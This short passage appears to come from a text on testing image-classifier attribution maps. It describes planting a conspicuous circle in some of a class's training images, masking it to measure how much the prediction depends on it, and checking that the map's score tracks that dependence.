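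The test is easy when a conspicuous circle alone determines the prediction. If only some of the class's training images include the circle, B is more likely to keep using the object as well. Masking the circle then shows how much of the class's probability depends on it in each image, and the map's score for the circle should rise and fall with that amount.
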